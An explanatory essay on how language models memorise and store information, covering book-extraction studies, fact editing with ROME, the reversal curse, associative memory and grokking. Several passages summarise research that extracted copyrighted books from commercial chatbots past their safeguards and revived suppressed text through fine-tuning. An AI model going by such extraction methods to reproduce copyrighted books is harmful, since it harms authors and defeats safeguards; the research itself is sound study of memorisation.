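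At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times what the weights could hold. (Morris and colleagues put the data at around 7 terabytes, but that would allow less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.) Even if the text could be compressed to a twelfth of its size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, the weights could hold less than a thousandth of it, whereas Chiang's server had a hundredth of the space it needed.

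A book, by contrast, is small. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of *The Great Gatsby* as 270,870 characters. The same 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 13,000 books of that length uncompressed, or about 160,000 at Chinchilla's compression rate for Wikipedia. Storing that many would leave no room for anything else, but a few hundred books would take up very little of the space.

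These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The networks whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have between about 80,000 and 7 million weights, so applying the rate of 3.6 bits per weight to 8 billion weights assumes it holds for a model over a thousand times larger. Random strings are also unlike prose, and developers don't train commercial models to the point where the models can memorise no more. The rate also varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar test on another family of small transformers, with random labels in place of random strings. At that rate the 8-billion-weight model could still hold nearly 3,000 uncompressed copies of *The Great Gatsby*. The conclusion that a model can't keep most of its training text, but could keep many whole books, doesn't depend on the exact rate.

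### Sharp books and missing books

Cooper and colleagues tested whether models keep whole books. They used 14 models with publicly available weights, and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would score only 0.5%. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book, then calculated how much of the book the extracted passages covered.

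The table gives that share for two novels under stricter thresholds. The developers of all three models had trained them on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

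The larger Llama 3.1 model had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but for most of the 200 books the extracted share was under 2%. Averages hide these differences between books. When Cooper and colleagues sampled passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from the same model. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model memorises very little of its training data even if the model has memorised a particular novelist's book.

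If a trained model is like a picture of its data, most of the picture is faint and a few patches are almost perfectly sharp. A JPEG, by contrast, has one quality setting for the whole picture. Which patches are sharp in a model depends partly on the popularity of the text and partly on the developers' choices. For example, the share of Paulo Coelho's bestseller *The Alchemist* that could be extracted was 49% for the larger Llama 3.1 model, but 4% and 6% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

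Some people doubt that such results reveal anything about the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times* if you measure exactly the right part of it and translate the result into English. Similarly, a prompt can supply the text that the model appears to recall. Morris and colleagues warn that people can get a model to output almost any string, so output alone doesn't prove memorisation.

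The toothpick objection fails when the prompt is far too short to contain the text the model produces. Cooper and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.1 model "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first 14 characters of *Harry Potter*, and it produced nearly the entire 300-page novel. They also had to supply the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on their measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

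They also ran the passage test in cases where the models should not have been able to memorise the books. With books from 2025, which appeared after the Llama models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. Phi-4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only famous passages from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

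The extracted shares are more likely to be too low than too high. Cooper and colleagues could extract about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the larger Llama 3.1 model with 50-token prompts from the book, and nearly four fifths with 800-token prompts. But anyone trying to read a novel this way would already need much of its text for the prompts. The 200 books also aren't a fair sample of Books3, since the researchers picked half of them by hand, including many popular titles.

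### Commercial chatbots

The companies that run commercial models add safeguards meant to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, mostly on books that the earlier study had found to be highly memorised. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results of their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

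| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The experiments also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of those with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended.

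The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and report single runs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights store. Any of the models could have memorised more than the table shows.

GPT-4.1 also produced a good example of what Chiang described. When the researchers tried *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters in the right forest, where a tall, gaunt figure emerges from the trees, but the wording was different, so none of it counted as extraction. The same model reproduced a chapter of another fantasy novel almost exactly.

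### What fine-tuning brought back

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that no longer recites books still has them in its weights. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of the average book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced an average of 49% of each book by 32 other authors, and 85 to 90% of some books, although the prompts contained none of the passages.

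Those percentages call for caution because the researchers counted any run of five or more matching words and combined the results of 100 attempts at each passage. Many five-word runs are common phrases. More than three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten, and only 5.6% were in runs of over 50. If only runs of over 50 words are counted, the models reproduced roughly 3% of the average book, but the share was much higher for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length.

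The fine-tuning texts were by another author, so they can't have supplied these passages. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on other texts and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories recovered very little. The pre-training data almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reactivates what pre-training left in the weights, as it did with the facts that Deeb and Roger's models had supposedly unlearned.

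Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights allowed a more direct comparison, because Meta has published versions from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The first version reproduced up to 92% of a book, again counting runs of five words, and as many as 2,680 words in a row. The second version reproduced only 10 to 25%. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the figure rose again to between 50 and 80%, so much of the text had remained in the model after the instruction training.

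The passages didn't always appear where the researchers expected them. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts from across the book. Across all the books, the misplaced passages were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be in the 10% of the book most similar to the prompt. Each part of a JPEG file belongs to one place in the picture, but a memorised passage doesn't seem to be tied to one place in the book in this way, and several different prompts can lead to it.

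## Are facts kept in a network like entries in a database?

A network might store single facts more neatly than it stores memorised passages. A database would store the capital of Austria as a record with two labelled fields containing "Austria" and "Vienna". The record has an address, so a program can go straight to it. A user can search by either field, asking for the capital of Austria or the country whose capital is Vienna. An administrator can correct or delete the record without changing any other. If networks stored facts this way, a company could fix a chatbot's mistake about one person in seconds and show that the old claim was gone.

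### Keys and values

Transformers have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token of the context to another. Feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights, process each position in the text separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared a feed-forward layer to a key-value store, the simplest kind of database, where a user supplies a key and gets back the value stored under it. In the network, each key and each value is a list of weights:

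1. The layer receives the text so far as a list of numbers.
2. It multiplies these numbers by the matching numbers in each key and adds the results. A high total means that the text fits the key well. Negative totals become zero.
3. It multiplies each value by its key's total and adds all the values together.

Each value makes some next tokens more probable and others less so. In one example, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more probable as the next word.

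Geva and colleagues looked for such patterns in a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 keys, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students what the pieces had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as text about television programmes.

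So the keys respond to patterns people can recognise, but few of these patterns look like records of facts, and one key usually responds to several. A database query also finds its answer in some record, whereas a layer usually produces its answer only by adding many partial answers together. A typical piece of text activates between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, which means hundreds at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single pair.

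### Three countries in two units

One reason why a key can serve several patterns is that a network may represent more features than it has units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and must signal whether a text is about France, Italy or Spain. It could use the values (1, 0) for France, (−0.6, 0.8) for Italy and (−0.6, −0.8) for Spain. If a text is about two countries, the layer adds their values. To check for a country, the next layer multiplies the two units by that country's own pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

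| The text is about | Values of the two units | Reading for France | Reading for Italy | Reading for Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| France and Italy | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All three | (−0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Two units can signal any one of three countries perfectly. When two countries are active together, the signal gets weaker, and when all three are, the signal for France disappears. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. Neither unit stands for a single country. If we switch off the second unit, the layer can still recognise France but can no longer tell Italy from Spain.

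Large models have room for far more features. In a layer with 1,024 units, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where identical directions overlap by 1. Ten other active features would typically change the reading of a feature by about 0.1 in total. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has units, with some interference between them.

Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to untangle superposed features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that this extra network is only slightly easier to interpret than the transformer's own key-value memories.

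### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Even if a fact is spread over many units, it might still have something like an address in a particular layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for such addresses. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly completed with "Seattle", and recorded all its internal values. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that it usually no longer predicted "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored the recorded values at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" became probable again, the restored values must have carried information about the answer.

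Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer near the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed much more than the attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

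Next they tried to change a fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of one feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. It takes the model's internal representation of "Eiffel Tower" as the key, finds a value that would make the model place the tower in Rome, and changes the weights so that the key produces that value.

An example with two weights shows how editing one fact can change another. Suppose a positive output means Paris and a negative one means Rome. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are 1 and 0.5. Both keys give 1, so both buildings are in Paris. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we could change the first weight to −1. Its output becomes −1, as intended, but the Louvre's falls to −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which also means Rome. If we change the weights to −1 and 2 instead, the tower gives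 −1 and the Louvre still gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. ROME's formula gives the second edit because it takes account of the other keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. But with only two weights, the edit can't also preserve the output for a third building. If that building's key were (0, 1), its output would go from 0.5 to 2.

The method worked well on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the share of cases in which the model preferred the new, false answer, and the share in which it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that should not have changed:

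| | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | True answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

On their project page, Meng and colleagues show that an edited model also used the new location in other contexts. It gave directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as if the tower were in Rome. They take this as evidence that the edit changed the model's knowledge and not just one sentence it can produce.

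Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing had found where facts are stored. For each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J completed correctly, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. ROME successfully changed many facts that appeared to be stored in layers it doesn't edit.

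In experiments by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%. Little variation was left to explain, because edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last. But this success across layers is itself a problem for the database analogy, because we wouldn't expect to correct a customer's address in a database by changing almost any record.

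A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total. If one layer contributes "Paris", a strong enough "Rome" from another can outweigh it, so the edit succeeds without removing the original. Editing a layer successfully therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to study how a model recalls facts, and object only to using it to decide where to edit.

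### Reading a fact backwards

Some real databases are also easier to search in one direction. In a printed phone book, you can quickly find a number from a name, and you can still find a name from a number by reading through the whole book. But Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is.

The researchers invented celebrities so that the models couldn't already have been trained on the facts. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for one group of people, and after it for another. After fine-tuning on the name-first sentences, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

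A small layer shows how this can happen. Suppose (1, 0) stands for Daphne Barrington and (0, 1) for the film's director. Training the layer from zero weights to turn the first into the second produces a layer whose second output copies its first input and whose first output is always 0. It correctly turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), which stands for nobody. The weights do contain the information, since someone inspecting them could work back from the director to the name, but the network has no way to run them in reverse.

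Training on more ordinary text is unlikely to solve the reversal curse. According to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because a few facts appear very often but most appear rarely, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

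Changing the training task also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which fills in missing stretches of text. On one reversed task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies another kind of model that fills in hidden tokens, and warns that swapping the two halves of a true sentence can make it false. Every poodle is a dog, but a model that learned to reverse this would wrongly conclude that every dog is a poodle.

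*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that models which predict the next token, even a one-layer transformer, can overcome the reversal curse if developers add suitable examples to the training data. The curse therefore results from how developers usually train these models rather than from a fixed limit of networks.

A model that answers in both directions may still store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) presents evidence that the remedies lead models to do this. If so, correcting one entry could leave the other wrong.

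### What an edit leaves behind

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it takes one edit to change the model's answer about where the Space Needle is and another to change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes further tests, mostly on GPT-2. After the edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". A prompt that started from Rome still led to text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still led to text that placed the tower in Paris. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. When the prompt described her by one of her films instead of naming her, the model still answered "French".

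Edits can also change facts they weren't meant to change. The post mentions a project that edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, after which the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". In the post's own experiments, editing in a false claim about what cheese is made from also changed the answer for some individual cheeses, but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese. The key for "cheese" presumably overlapped more with the keys for those cheeses than with the key for "fromage", as the Louvre's key overlapped with the Eiffel Tower's in the two-weight example.

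These tests are informal. They use a handful of prompts on small, old models and don't measure how often each failure occurs. Some of the questions also have no right answer. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, nobody could say which tower would be the most famous in Paris, or whether Gustave Eiffel would have worked in Italy.

Even in a database, changing one record may not update every copy of a fact. If an administrator changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, every search that uses the record will return Rome, but a list of Paris landmarks entered separately will still include the tower. Database designers avoid this by storing each fact once and deriving everything else from it. Gradient descent isn't constrained to store facts this way. Training on a guidebook, a history of Paris and a film review can change the weights in different ways, and the model may use different traces of the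 same fact to answer different questions.

Deleting a fact is no easier than changing it. Models that have supposedly unlearned facts recover most of them after a little fine-tuning on other facts.

### Putting the facts somewhere else

Developers who want facts stored as database entries can keep them outside the weights. Many chatbots already search for documents and add them to the context, but the model may still rely on what it learned in training. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from learning the facts in the first place.

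The researchers began with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. A helper model marked individual facts in it and copied 54.6 million of them into a database. Before each marked fact, the training text contained a query, such as "Napoleon, Birth Date", followed by the database's answer. The models learned to write the query as usual, but the researchers left the answer out of the error that training reduces, so the weights were not adjusted to predict it. In use, the model writes a query, the database supplies the answer, and the model continues from there.

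The researchers trained an ordinary model and a lookup model, each with 382 million weights, on the same text. They measured how many claims in the biographies each one wrote were accurate, and how well it completed short factual statements:

| Model | Accurate claims in biographies | Correct short completions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup, with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
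| Lookup, with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With its database, the lookup model came close to a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which scored 34.0% and 60.5%. It also did about as well as the ordinary model on general tests of language understanding. Evidently, a network doesn't need to store facts such as Napoleon's birthday to write well about him.

The bottom row is less encouraging because the lookup model, without its database, still did about three quarters as well as the ordinary one on short completions. It must have learned many facts anyway, or learned to guess them from the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues stress how far the scores fall, but they accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

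This affects their claim about deletion. In a test with 200 invented authors, they removed some of the authors' entries from the database. The model then behaved like one that had never seen those entries, and kept its other abilities. But because the authors were invented, the model couldn't have learned anything about them in pre-training. Deleting Napoleon's entry might leave a second copy of the facts in the weights. The method also covers only facts about named things that fit a short formula, and nobody has yet tested it on a large model.

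### "The model IS the database"

Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, takes the database comparison literally. In an April 2026 video, summarised in daax-dev's *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), he argues that a language model is physically a graph database, a type that stores things and the links between them. His software, *LARQL*, has the motto "The model IS the database." When a user types a command to describe France, it returns Paris as the capital, French as the language, Europe as the continent and Spain as a neighbour. Hay also added, without any training, the new fact that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon, and the model repeated it.

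These demonstrations fit what Geva and Meng found and show that people can get some facts out of the weights without prompting the model. They don't address most of the evidence about how the model itself uses the facts. The reversal curse, Hase's results and the surviving Paris tower all concern things that a database does easily. A list that names only Spain among France's neighbours is also incomplete. Axorum, in a largely favourable report on Hay's work, notes that the model has been shown to recall his inserted facts only when asked about them directly. Nobody has shown that the model can reason from them, or that the method would work in models much larger than his, which has 4 billion weights. Axorum also points out that writing "be careful with money" into a model would let it repeat the advice but wouldn't make it careful.

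The blogger tsp (2026) argues the opposite in *LLMs Do Not Remember Facts, They Encode Patterns*, saying that inside a network "there are no explicit facts, rules, or entries". On this account, a prompt about Austria's capital puts the network in a state where "Vienna" is very probable, and the network never looks up a record. That is a fair description of the calculation, and it explains why a model can produce a fluent false statement as easily as a true one.

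But networks learn individual facts as well as general patterns. No general pattern of language or geography makes Vienna the capital of Austria rather than Salzburg. If a model reliably gets this right without help from its context, its weights must contain the information in some form. The post also claims that the design of modern networks largely forces them to learn reusable patterns instead of individual facts. Networks that learn 50,000 random labels, or recite most of a novel, are clear counterexamples. ROME can also change where a model locates one building while leaving most similar buildings alone, which would be hard to explain if the weights held nothing specific to that building.

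### Memories that work by similarity

The older idea of an associative memory fits the evidence better than either extreme. In 1972, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen each described such a memory, in which a single grid of weights stores many key-value pairs on top of one another. The ROME editing method builds directly on this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, since any layer that only multiplies and adds can serve as an associative memory.

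Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, contrast ordinary computer memory, which needs an item's exact address, with associative memory, which needs only something similar to the key and returns the best match. Human memory often works this way too, as when a few notes bring back a whole song.

The analogy accounts for several results. Because the keys overlap, editing one fact can disturb its neighbours. Each pair runs from key to value, so the reverse needs a separate pair. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) relies on the keys being nearly at right angles to one another, which keeps interference small when one layer holds many pairs.

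An associative memory also has no equivalent of "record not found". In the two-weight example before the edit, a museum that the network had not been trained on, with the key (0.8, 0.6), would give 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. That is a stronger signal for Paris than the Eiffel Tower gives, and it arises because the museum's key resembles those of places the network had been trained on. A full language model can learn to say that it doesn't know, but the recall step by itself returns an answer for any key.

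For a layer that multiplies and adds, the comparison is exact in one respect. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that gradient descent builds up the weights of such a layer as a sum of contributions from the training examples, and that each example affects a new output in proportion to its similarity to the new input. In the doubling network, (1, 2) contributed 0.4 to the final weight and (2, 4) contributed 1.6, so when the input is 10, the first example contributes 4 to the output of 20 and the second contributes 16. This split can't be recovered from the final weight alone, so a network can be a memory of its examples in this mathematical sense even if no one can read them from its weights.

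A hologram is a more vivid analogy for the same idea. To make one, a laser beam is split in two. One half bounces off an object and meets the other half, the reference beam, at a photographic plate, which records how the two interfere. Shining the reference beam on the plate brings back the image. Every part of the plate holds information about every part of the scene, and one plate can store many images if each is recorded with a different reference beam. *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?*, presented as rough notes, compares the weights to the plate and the prompt to the reference beam.

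The hologram illustrates superposition well, but it misleads in two ways. A hologram can be read in both directions, because light from the original object, shone on the plate, recreates the reference beam, but a model trained in the usual way often can't be. The facts in a network also overlap without being spread evenly over all of it. If every part held every memory, damage anywhere would blur everything slightly. In Geva's model, though, at least half of the pairs in a layer typically have a total of zero for a given piece of text, and removing any one of those wouldn't change the layer's output for that text.

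## Are learned regularities rules or collections of special cases?

A network has to learn the capital of Austria as a separate fact, whereas most English past tenses follow a pattern. Anyone who knows that most verbs add "-ed" can form the past tense of a verb they have never seen. Only about 180 verbs, such as "come" and "feel", break the pattern.

The analogies for training imply different things about what a network should learn from such verbs. If training is compression, the network should find a short rule and a list of exceptions, like the doubling rule with its switched weight. If training is practice, it should form a habit that is reliable on familiar verbs and less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Two less flattering comparisons suggest that the network learns no rule. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch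 together pieces of their training text based on how often the pieces occur together, without reference to meaning. Other critics call training "curve fitting", in which the network draws a curve through its examples and reads new answers off it.

Every network fits a curve to its training examples, so the phrase "curve fitting" does little to show whether a network has learned a rule or a collection of special cases. The doubling rule is itself a line through its training examples, and the curve that gave 56 for the input 10 fitted its own examples just as closely. The way to tell is to test the network on cases unlike its training examples. A rule applies to those cases as it does to any others, whereas a method that recombines examples should do worse the less a new case resembles an old one.

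### Wept, clung and membled

Most linguists in the 1980s thought that people speak correctly because they follow grammatical rules, even if they can't state them. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) proposed instead that speech can fit a rule without the speaker following one, and illustrated this with a honeycomb. Balls of wax pressed together form a regular pattern that we can describe with a rule, though the wax doesn't contain the rule.

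To show that language could work the same way, they trained a small network to turn verbs into their past tenses. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight from each input to each output, 211,600 in all. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel with a certain type of consonant on either side. No unit stood for a whole word or for the ending "-ed".

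Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it soon did well on past-tense forms such as "came". Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. For about the next twenty passes through the list, the network favoured forms such as "comed" over the correct ones, then gradually recovered. Children often go through a similar sequence, saying "came", later "comed", and later "came" again.

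The network also produced past tenses for 86 verbs outside its training data. It gave both "weeped" and "wept", and both "clinged" and "clung". One of its answers for "sip" was "sept", apparently by analogy with "sleep" and "slept". It turned "type" into "typeded" and "mail" into "membled".

In *On Language and Connectionism*, a 1988 rebuttal, Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs in this test. For six of them, including "jump", no answer was strong enough to count as a response. They blamed the failures on the network having no way to represent "any verb". It had learned only responses to particular sounds, whereas the rule "add -ed" works on a verb whatever it sounds like.

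English speakers seem to have something like a rule for adding "-ed" to form the past tense. They add it to the odd-sounding invented verb "ploamph" as reliably as to the more natural "plip". Resemblance to familiar irregular verbs affects which irregular forms they accept. They readily accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". Pinker and Prince therefore proposed that speakers form regular past tenses by rule and remember irregular ones. Similar words are easier to remember together, which would explain why irregular verbs come in families such as "blow", "grow" and "throw".

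Some of Pinker and Prince's objections apply to Rumelhart and McClelland's network rather than to networks in general. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only sounds cannot get both right, but one that also receives information about meaning could. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, report that newer networks overcome most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. However, the original network's resemblance to children is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 verbs all at once, which they acknowledge exaggerated the change.

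Researchers also dispute how rule-like people are. According to McClelland and Patterson, children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and people's use of it depends on a verb's sound and meaning, as we'd expect from a network but not from a uniform rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, find it unclear who won the debate. It is hard to settle partly because the two theories predict the same past tense for most verbs. "Walked" could come from a rule or from similarity to "talked", so the right answer doesn't show which one produced it.

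### Invented adjectives

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for cases where the theories disagree. They studied how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. For each ending, the researchers generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive". They checked that neither these words nor the nouns based on them appeared in GPT-J's training data.

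They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs, which they fitted to the same data. One program extracts rules, and the other compares a new adjective with stored ones. The table gives the share of cases in which the best version of each program agreed with GPT-J:

| Ending | Rule program | Similarity program |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
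| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The rule program turned "pepulative" into "pepulativity" because its most reliable rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The best similarity program counts every occurrence of a word, and one of the words most like "pepulative" is "manipulative". "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so that program chose "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

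Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples. The table alone only weakly supports this. The gap for "-ive" is not statistically significant, and even the better program's predictions differed from GPT-J's about three times in ten on the variable endings. Their other evidence is stronger. Across nearly 49,000 adjectives from the training data, GPT-J preferred the more common noun 89.5% of the time. The figure was still 84% for "-ive", where the ending is a poor guide to which noun is more common, so GPT-J's weights must hold information about many individual words. The frequency of individual words also affected its preferences with regular endings, which wouldn't happen if it were applying a rule.

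The parrot comparison fits this result fairly well, except that a parrot can't supply the noun for an adjective it has never heard.

### Addition on a clock face

Arithmetic is a better place than English to look for a network that follows a strict rule, because English is irregular and arithmetic has no exceptions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in the clock arithmetic that Liu and Lu later used, where 112 + 3 = 2. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

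The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers on a circle and turns from one to another. A clock face with 12 hours shows the method. To add 9 and 5:

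1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. This gives A = 270° and B = 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for A, and −0.87 and 0.5 for B.
2. Combine them using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
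3. Score every possible answer. If an answer lies at angle C, its score is cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less.

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so the correct answer is 2. It lies at 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

The trouble is that the neighbouring answers score almost as well. The answer 3 gets 0.87 here, and on a circle with 113 positions a neighbour would get 0.998. The network solves this by doing the same calculation at several speeds. Suppose the clock has another hand, which moves 150° for every hour:

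| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Now no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five speeds. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

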